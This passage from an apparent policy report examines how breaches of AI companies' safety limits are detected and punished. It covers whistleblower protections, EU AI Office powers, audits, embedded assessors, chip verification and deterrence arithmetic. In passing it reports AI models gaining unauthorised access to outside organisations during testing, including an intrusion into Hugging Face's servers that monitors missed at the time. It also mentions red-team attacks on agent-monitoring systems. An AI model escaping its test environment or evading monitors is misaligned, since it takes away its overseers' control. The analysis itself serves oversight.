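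The researchers replied on 8 October in posts on X and in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each remembers a different explanation:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing |
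| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from material before sending it |
| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Both sides agree that the researchers dealt with outside safety groups and that OpenAI cited the handling of information as its reason for dismissing them. Wang also accepts that she opened the e-mail. They mainly disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI says its policies were "clear", whereas the letter says that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its policies during the work. Balesni says that he kept his managers informed and that board members and senior executives knew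 about his outside work.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI could have had a clear rule against sharing model designs but no clear rule about what its contact person could tell METR. The written policies, the messages and the notes from the company's investigation would show which rules each researcher had broken, if any. OpenAI has published none of these records.

### What the later reports add

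Further details came out over the following weeks. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, which had given the company other reasons to worry about secrecy.

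The outside expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety group that had examined the intrusion alongside METR. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with him were set to delete messages automatically (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The setting doesn't show what they wrote, since people use it for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. The deletions may have destroyed the best evidence for either side.

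The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. In an internal memo that it gave to NPR, OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, including continued access for outside assessors. The pilot that OpenAI announced in November includes METR, so their fear has not yet come true.

Their other fear, that colleagues would stop speaking up, is harder to check. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". An employee who isn't sure what led to the dismissals may avoid even the outside contacts that OpenAI permits. The company could reduce that risk by publishing its rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, without revealing anything about the three.

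On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI about what they called its firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They gave the company until 13 November to answer and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information.

Calling the researchers "whistleblowers" assumes that they were reporting a breach, which nobody has shown. In their letter, they describe their outside contacts as a normal part of their jobs and do not say that they were reporting a breach. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, criticizes OpenAI more narrowly, for promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for sharing it. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. The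 criticism is fair if the researchers passed on only what OpenAI had agreed to share, but an agreement to let METR examine one incident would not have allowed staff to discuss model designs privately.

The lawmakers' letter also contains a clearer example of employees raising a concern. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers write that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin does not name the two employees.

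If that account is right, people with the power to act had heard about the weakness well before the intrusion. OpenAI later replayed the events through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers built those monitors knowing what had happened, so the monitors may have done better in the replay than they would have at the time. Even so, the result suggests that the warning was worth acting on.

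### Who is protected under California law

SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a salesperson or a billing engineer. It also excludes contractors, such as the outside workers whose traffic bypassed Anthropic's biological weapons filters. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

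A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53, for example by failing to follow its published safety framework.

The employee can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish the employee for this or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the problem, and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its framework partly overlaps with these requirements.

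An employee outside this group can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected violation of a law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53's narrow definition therefore matters most when an employee wants to warn of a danger that is not illegal. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule, but the general law would not protect a billing engineer who did the same.

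Neither law protects an employee who tells a journalist or a private safety group. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that would protect disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A company needs to keep some information secret, and a private group has no legal duty to protect it. If OpenAI dismissed the three researchers only for what they told outsiders, these laws would probably not protect them. They might have a case if they had also reported a violation or a catastrophic danger internally and could show that the internal report contributed to their dismissal.

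The hardest part of a retaliation claim is often proving the reason for the dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation.

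Both California laws make this easier. An employee only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. A general reference to a "pattern of misconduct" would not be enough in court.

### The EU channel and the proposed federal law

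The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models under the EU AI Act, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can report suspected violations of the Act in any official EU language and can stay anonymous even when answering follow-up questions.

At first, the channel offered confidentiality but little protection against dismissal. The EU's whistleblower directive did not cover violations of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported a violation was legally protected only if the report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data privacy.

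The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Unlike the California laws, it can also protect someone who goes to the press. The person must normally have reported to the authorities first and waited three months, or six in some cases, without appropriate action. They need not wait if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be pointless. National laws implement these rules, so they would be of little use to someone dismissed by a California company in San Francisco.

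The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it. They point out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, so those laws did not help the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who warned in 2024 about risks that were not yet illegal.

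### An engineer who finds too many customers

Suppose Lena works on billing for a large AI developer in California that has capped access to its most powerful model at 50 organisations, and she notices that it is invoicing 63. All 63 organisations are respectable, nobody has misused the model, and she has no reason to think anyone's life is in danger.

Her protection depends mainly on where the company made the promise. If the cap is in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, exceeding it probably violates state law. If the cap appeared only in a blog post, exceeding it may not be illegal.

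| Whom Lena tells | The cap is in the safety framework | The cap is only in a blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Probably not protected |
| California's attorney general | Protected | Probably not protected |
| The SEC | Protected if she reasonably believes the company misled investors | The same |
| A safety group such as METR | Not protected | Not protected |
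| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

Lena isn't a covered employee under SB 53, because managing dangerous incidents is not her job. In the first column, she relies on the general whistleblower law, which requires only a suspected violation. A colleague who tests the model for dangerous abilities could also use SB 53 for the same report, with the same burden of proof. Neither of them has to report a danger, as long as the cap is in the framework.

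The absence of danger matters in the second column, because even the colleague could not argue that 13 extra respectable customers pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The federal bill would probably not help either, because there is no violation of federal law, no danger to report and no theft risk that Lena knows of. Her best legal argument might be the one in the Google complaint, that the company had used the cap to reassure investors while ignoring it.

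She may not know which column applies to her. The company might have moved the cap from its framework to a blog post a few weeks earlier, or its lawyers might count several subsidiaries as one organisation. She doesn't have to be right, but her belief that the company broke the law must be reasonable. A dated copy of the framework would help her show that her belief was reasonable.

Lena could take the invoices to a lawyer before telling anyone else. Federal law protects people from trade secret claims if they show confidential material to a lawyer or a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection would not cover her if she sent the invoices to METR.

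## What regulators can demand to see

A regulator that can demand a company's records doesn't have to wait for an employee like Lena to bring it the invoices. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had this power over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. By early December it had sent questions to dozens of companies but had announced no fines. In the United States, federal officials depend more on what companies agree to show them.

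### The AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over these companies, and the AI Office carries out most of the work:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documents the Act requires, and other information | It needs the information to assess whether the company complies with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate a model through an API or by more direct means, including its source code | The documents were not enough, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
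| 93 | Require a company to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to add safeguards must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently |

A systemic risk is one that the most capable models could pose to the public across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

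Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the AI Office doubts that it tested the latest one. The Office can ask for the dated test report. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, it can request access to the model and run its own test, or appoint independent experts to do so. If that test raises a serious concern, the Commission can require more safeguards. The developer may then offer a commitment, which the Commission can make legally binding.

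The Commission can also fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Microsoft did not risk such a fine in 2024 when it wrongly told a newspaper that its India tests had not used GPT-4. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Companies have had duties under this part of the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, did not move the August 2026 date. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

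The procedures for using the stronger powers took effect on 10 August, in an implementing regulation reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how a company must give access to its model, how the Commission chooses experts, and how the company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

### Requests for information, but no penalties yet

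The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how these developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can issue another and then impose a fine.

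The hardest questions went to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face intrusion, and to Anthropic, which had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU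 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not announced any such order.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team that size can examine a few serious cases, but it couldn't compare every developer's customer list with its access logs each day. The Office will often depend on outside tips. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to systemic risks, and it also has online channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

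In the Hugging Face case, the information came from OpenAI. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a corporate blog post". Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU when it published the post or afterwards.

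### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

Lawyers doubt that the Commission can penalise OpenAI or Anthropic for these incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing those models as well as from using them. But a company generally becomes a model's provider by putting it on the market. The Commission's case would therefore be strongest if the model was already on the EU market when it escaped, and much weaker if the company had never released it.

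The exclusion doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. The models' break-in to Hugging Face's servers doesn't seem to meet that definition, because nobody at OpenAI meant to test them there.

The answer matters most for capability thresholds that apply during development, such as OpenAI's Critical level. If the lawyers are right, a developer could ignore such a threshold for months without giving the AI Office grounds to act, as long as it hadn't released the model.

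### What the Code of Practice makes companies report

The Act's duties are broad. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes in more detail how a company can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

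Under the safety chapter, a company that has signed must send the AI Office:

- Its full safety framework, within five business days of adopting or changing it. A changed version must come with a dated log that explains the changes.
- A Model Report for each new model, normally by the day of release. This describes the risks the company assessed, its safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.
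- An initial report of any serious incident involving the model. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

At least once a year, the company must also assess whether it has followed its own framework, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. That assessment would be one of the most useful documents for the AI Office when looking for a breach. The Code normally requires independent evaluators to test the model as well.

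Under these rules, a company would find it hard to hide a revision of its safety framework from the AI Office for more than about a week. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change. Neither deadline applies to a limit that appears only in a usage policy or a blog post, such as OpenAI's old ban on military use.

A company also doesn't have to report every breach when it happens. Exceeding a cap of 50 customers by 13 is not a serious incident if none of them causes harm. Anthropic would probably not have had to file an incident report either for the eleven months in which its biological weapons filters were off for outside workers, because it found no clearly concerning misuse. A lapse like that should still appear in the yearly assessment if the company has noticed it.

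The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv which developers had received her questions about safety. The Code could therefore help regulators learn of breaches sooner without doing much to inform the public sooner.

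### Voluntary access in the United States

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like licensing. That June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can do this.

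Officials with early access can test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They may find a dangerous ability that the company missed. But they would have to ask for the company's internal records to learn whether it followed its own procedures, and the company could say no. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't judge how much officials see.

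In the White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An evaluator usually tests a model, while an auditor checks records against a rule, so a company that chose an evaluator could keep its promise without showing anyone its customer list. Because the promise concerns access for an outside organisation, officials would learn only what that organisation or the company told them.

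Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Once American officials have opened an investigation, usually with some reason for suspicion, they can also compel a company to hand over records, as California's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI.

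### The records that would prove a breach

The right to demand records helps a regulator only if it knows which records to ask for. The table lists, for each of three kinds of limit, the records that would settle an accusation that a company exceeded it.

| Limit | Records that would prove or disprove a breach | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 approved organisations | The dated wording of the cap, the approvals, the access logs, and contracts showing which subsidiaries share an account | The developer, and any cloud company that resells the model |
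| No military customers | The dated usage policy, customer contracts, and resellers' terms and customer lists | The developer and its resellers |
| Extra safeguards above a capability threshold | All test results with dates and model versions, the decision on the model's rating, and logs of its training, its use and the safeguards running at the time | The developer; outside evaluators hold their own results |

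The three arrangements reach different parts of this evidence:

| Limit | EU AI Office | US access before release | Outside auditor or evaluator under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on organisations | Yes, if the cap is one of the safeguards the company relies on under the Act | No | Only if the company opens its customer records |
| Ban on military customers | The policy, but probably not the customer list | No | Only if the company opens its customer records |
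| Capability threshold | Yes for models on the EU market; disputed for models used only inside the company | The model's abilities, but not necessarily the company's decisions | An evaluator can test abilities; an auditor could check decisions |

The AI Office can demand information only to check compliance with the Act, and breaking a promise doesn't necessarily violate the Act. Whether the Office could demand the list of organisations given access under the cap depends largely on why the company adopted the cap. The Code of Practice gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. If a developer argues in its Model Report that a powerful hacking model is acceptably safe because only 50 vetted organisations can use it, the list is evidence about whether the risk is acceptable, and the Office would have a good case for demanding it. If the company announced the cap in a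 blog post because it was short of computing power, the Office would struggle to explain why it needed the list.

A ban on military customers is even harder to check. The Act requires a developer to document its acceptable use policy, so the AI Office can find out what the rule was on a given date. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it contains no general duty to enforce a usage policy. It is also harder to check sales made through a reseller. In a case like the Pentagon's use of Azure, the Office could ask OpenAI for its contract with Microsoft, but Microsoft, which was selling another company's model, would have the customers' names.

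The EU's powers are best suited to capability thresholds, because the Act requires testing and safeguards for the most capable models. An official would need every test result, including those from runs the company considered failures. Otherwise a developer could test a model ten times and hand over only the three lowest scores. The American tests before release give officials their own result to compare with the company's, as the West Virginia team's road measurements did for the regulators in California.

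### Third-party reviews of a company's own framework

None of these arrangements directly checks whether a company has kept all the promises in its safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent organisation compare the framework with evidence from inside the company and report whether the company has complied.

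They discuss who should do the review, what evidence the reviewer should see, how to judge compliance, how much to publish, what the company should do about the findings, and when reviews should take place. For each question they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer, so a company can start small. They accept that a review could expose sensitive information, cost money and damage a company's reputation, but argue that practices from other industries can reduce these problems, though not eliminate them.

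A review like this could have caught Anthropic's late evaluations, and perhaps the missing filters. It would work less well for disputes about wording, such as the one OpenAI had over "in conjunction with". Requiring companies to settle such questions in writing before the review began would help.

### Assessors inside the company

A yearly review can miss problems that arise between visits. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, want assessors to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. These assessors could talk to staff, read internal documents and examine the systems that monitor AI agents. Regulators already place inspectors on site in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production.

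In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The two visits show that even one assessor with good access can find something new, but that assessors depend heavily on the company for that access.

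Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company should give assessors any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. Serious problems that the company doesn't fix should go to its board or another oversight body, and to a government if nothing else works.

They also answer the main objections:

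| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Assessors will see trade secrets, some by accident | Vet and supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they can take off site, and delay their moves to competitors |
| Outside access makes theft easier | Working in the company's offices allows stronger physical security than remote access |
| Assessors may find wrongdoing that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity | Agree in advance how to publish findings, redact sensitive details and respond to legal demands |
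| The work takes staff time and money | Use standard contracts and appoint a contact person for the assessors |

The replies on secrecy and cost are convincing, since banks and nuclear plants have the same problems and still admit inspectors. The reply on lawsuits is weaker. Agreed procedures may reassure an honest company, but a company that knows it has broken the law still has a good reason to keep assessors out, and a voluntary arrangement allows it to do so.

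Assessors could also become too friendly with the company, or too dependent on it. Charnock and colleagues would protect assessors' independence by letting them control the text of their reports. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would tell readers if a removal affected their conclusions. That should make it harder for the company to weaken a report, but the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed remains if companies still choose and pay their assessors.

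In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher suggests similar auditors for AI companies as one way to enforce an international ban on some AI research. Such auditors would also suit more ordinary limits, but a government would first have to find enough people who understand the work.

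Assessors still need to be assigned the right things to check. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to start with how AI agents are monitored and restricted, and whether models behave as intended. Those priorities are sensible after the summer's incidents, but an assessor who kept to them would have no reason to count customers.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Countries that don't trust each other would need stronger checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how rival states could check that neither was secretly breaking an agreement on large AI projects, without handing over their models or code. An inspector would need to confirm that the chips' owner had described its work truthfully and had no undeclared large projects.

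One proposal has six layers of checks, each of which could catch a violation if the others failed. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips that record the chips' activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

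In an invented example, a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days (10,000 × 24 × 90). The company declares jobs that used 19 million. Inspectors estimate from electricity sensors that the chips were busy for 20 million, which leaves 1 million chip-hours unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those hours amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about a seventieth of the SB 53 threshold, too little to train a new frontier model. It could be enough for a good deal of undeclared fine-tuning or testing, or the gap could be an error in the estimate.

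Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, analyse the data in ways that keep it confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. More immediately, much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. They expect a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

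For a capability threshold, these checks could eventually prove which model a company trained and whether it tested that model. They would be little help with a cap on customers, because a chip's electricity use doesn't show who is sending the requests. One of the simpler ideas in Scher's catalogue would suit the cap better. At least five employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that the company was following the rule. If Lena signed for billing, she would first have to compare 63 invoices with a limit of 50.

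## How long each breach lasted, what exposed it and what it cost

Lena could find her company's 13 extra customers by comparing its invoices with one number. Most of the real breaches were harder to spot, and the public took between five days and about eight years to learn of them.

The table lists 11 cases in the order they began. The lag shown is the public detection lag. "Known inside" gives the earliest date by which someone at the company is known to have had the facts, even if that person could not act on them. The table leaves out disputes where the start date depends on how one reads the rule, such as the one over whether an OpenAI model had reached the Critical level.

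| Case and limit | Start | Known inside | Public | Lag | What exposed it | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen: US limit on nitrogen oxides | July 2008 | 2006 | September 2015 | 7 years 2 months | Outside measurement, then regulators | $4.3 billion in federal penalties, plus a separate settlement | Established; guilty plea |
| Facebook: honesty about users' control of their data | Late 2012 | By September 2013 | March 2018 | About 5 years | Press reports | $5 billion | Alleged; settled |
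| Twitter: honesty about the use of security data | 2014 | Date not known | 2019 | About 5 years | The company's disclosure | $150 million | Practice disclosed; violation alleged and settled |
| Meta: no users under 13 | 2015 or earlier | By 2018 | November 2023 | About 8 years | A leak, then state investigators | Up to $17.1 billion, which also covers other claims | Alleged; settled |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: joint approval before release | By November 2022 | By early 2023 | June 2024 | About 18 months | A former employee | None known | Use of GPT-4 confirmed; missing approval alleged |
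| OpenAI: no military use | 2023 | 2023 | March 2026 | More than 2 years | Journalists with unnamed sources | None known | Alleged; the limit probably did not apply |
| Google: no AI for weapons | July 2024 | July 2024 | February 2026 | 19 months | A former employee | None known | Alleged |
| Anthropic: filters against biological weapons | May 2025 | About April 2026 | August 2026 | About 15 months | The company's disclosure | None known | Gap admitted |
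| xAI: limit on model dishonesty | August 2025 | By September 2025 | September 2025 | About a month | Outsiders comparing documents | None known | Score published; xAI says the limit did not apply |
| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | By 5 February 2026 | By 5 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 5 days from the system card | Outsiders comparing documents | None known | Disputed |
| Anthropic: approved users only for Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 | About 2 weeks | An outside tip | None known | Established; outsiders exceeded the limit |

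In at least nine of the 11 cases, people inside the company knew the facts before the public did. The clearest exception is Mythos Preview, where Anthropic learned of the unauthorised use from an outsider.

Someone can know the facts without recognising a breach. Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023 (The Intercept, 2024), about seven months before OpenAI dropped its military ban. According to WIRED, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Had Banned Military Use*, some OpenAI employees discovered that the Pentagon was experimenting with the models, but others were confused about what the policy meant and whether it applied to Microsoft.

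Outsiders raised concerns about Volkswagen, xAI, GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos Preview. Former employees exposed the India test and the Google request, and a departing employee's leak led investigators to Meta's figures. Twitter and Anthropic disclosed their own lapses. No auditor was the first to expose any of the 11 cases.

Outsiders noticed soonest when the evidence was in published documents, as with xAI and GPT-5.3-Codex. When it was in internal records, the public usually didn't find out for more than a year. Volkswagen's exhaust could be measured all along, but years passed before anyone ran the right test on the affected cars. Regulators then needed another 16 months and an employee's help to establish the cause of the excess emissions.

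The four older cases all ended in large payments. Each involved a law or consent order that a government was willing to enforce. None of the seven AI cases has led to a known penalty. California has sued OpenAI, but the lawsuit concerns the company's development and testing of advanced models in general.

The AI cases also have shorter lags. Most of the AI limits in the table are only a few years old, so a breach of one of those that takes seven years to surface can't be in the table yet. The shorter lags therefore don't show that AI companies are easier to catch.

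### How several weak detection routes add up

Suppose a developer has exceeded its cap of 50 customers. In any given month there is a 2% chance that an employee reports it, a 1% chance that a journalist finds out, and a 1% chance that an outsider works it out from customers' announcements. The chance that all three miss it is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96%, which leaves a 4% chance that at least one succeeds. In general, the combined monthly chance is:

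P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If that chance stays the same every month, a breach lasts an average of 1 ÷ P months before anyone exposes it. Here P is 3.95%, so the average is about 25 months.

Suppose the company also hires an auditor who visits every quarter and has a 50% chance of catching the breach each time. That is equivalent to a monthly chance of about 21%, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly 0.5. Combined with the other routes, this raises P to about 24%.

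| | Three weak routes | With the quarterly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lag | 25 months | 4 months |
| Chance of exposure within a year | 38% | 96% |
| Chance of staying hidden for five years | 9% | Almost zero |

Doubling the monthly chance that an employee speaks up, from 2% to 4%, would cut the expected lag only to about 17 months.

The formula assumes that the routes are independent, and often they aren't. If the auditor, the compliance team and the regulator all work from the same customer list, all three will miss a customer left off it. One route can also make another more likely to succeed, as happened with the road tests and the regulators' questions at Volkswagen.

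In the calculation above, an auditor that "catches half of breaches" has an independent 50% chance of detecting each breach at every audit. But an auditor might instead always catch the half that fall within the audit's scope and always miss the rest. Those within scope would then last about a month and a half on average, until the next audit, and the others would still last 25 months. The overall average would be about 13 months instead of four. Facebook's assessor had this kind of blind spot, and repeating the same assessment every two years did little to fix it.

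If the company hides its extra customers well enough to halve the chance of discovery through each of the three weak routes, the expected lag doubles to about 50 months. The chances of discovery can also change over time. A growing breach may become easier to notice, while evidence disappears as staff leave and old logs are deleted.

Data on workplace fraud suggest that concealment is normal and that audits help. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases from its members. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* found that perpetrators made no attempt at concealment in only 11% of cases and created false paper documents in 39%.

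Organisations that carried out surprise audits caught frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months at those that didn't. The audits may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that use them probably have other good controls too.

### When a breach pays

A company deciding whether to break a limit can weigh what it would gain against what it would probably lose. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set out the basic condition. A person who is neutral about risk breaks a rule if:

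g > p × f

Here g is the gain, p is the probability of being caught and punished, and f is the fine.

Suppose each of the 13 extra customers brings the developer $2 million in profit, or $26 million in total. The breach lasts a year, so the three weak routes have a 38% chance of exposing it. If exposure always led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $68 million (26 ÷ 0.38) to make the breach unprofitable. With the quarterly audit, a fine of just over $27 million would be enough.

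California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If the whole breach counted as one violation, the expected penalty would be at most $380,000, a small fraction of the gain. Even the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill would have been too low.

The law doesn't define how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $13 million, half the gain, if each extra customer counted as a violation, but $365 million, more than the gain, if each day did. The attorney general would have to persuade a court to count by day and to impose the maximum for each violation.

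The 38% also overstates the chance of a penalty, because exposure often doesn't lead to a fine. If the attorney general sued and won in only one case in four, that chance would fall below 10%.

A fine can be based on the harm from a breach rather than set to wipe out the company's gain. Polinsky and Shavell show that such a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of a penalty. Suppose the breach creates a one-in-200 chance of an accident that does $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 million, so with a 38% chance of a penalty the fine should be about $13 million.

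In their simplest model, the cheapest policy is to inspect rarely and set the fine as high as the offender can pay, because inspections cost money and fines cost society almost nothing. They also list reasons this may not work in practice. Juries may be reluctant to convict when the penalty is severe, and offenders may try harder to avoid detection. Evasion is particularly worrying for AI limits because the developer holds most of the evidence, and a ruinous fine would give it a strong reason not to keep the logs that could prove a breach.

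### What reputation and contracts add

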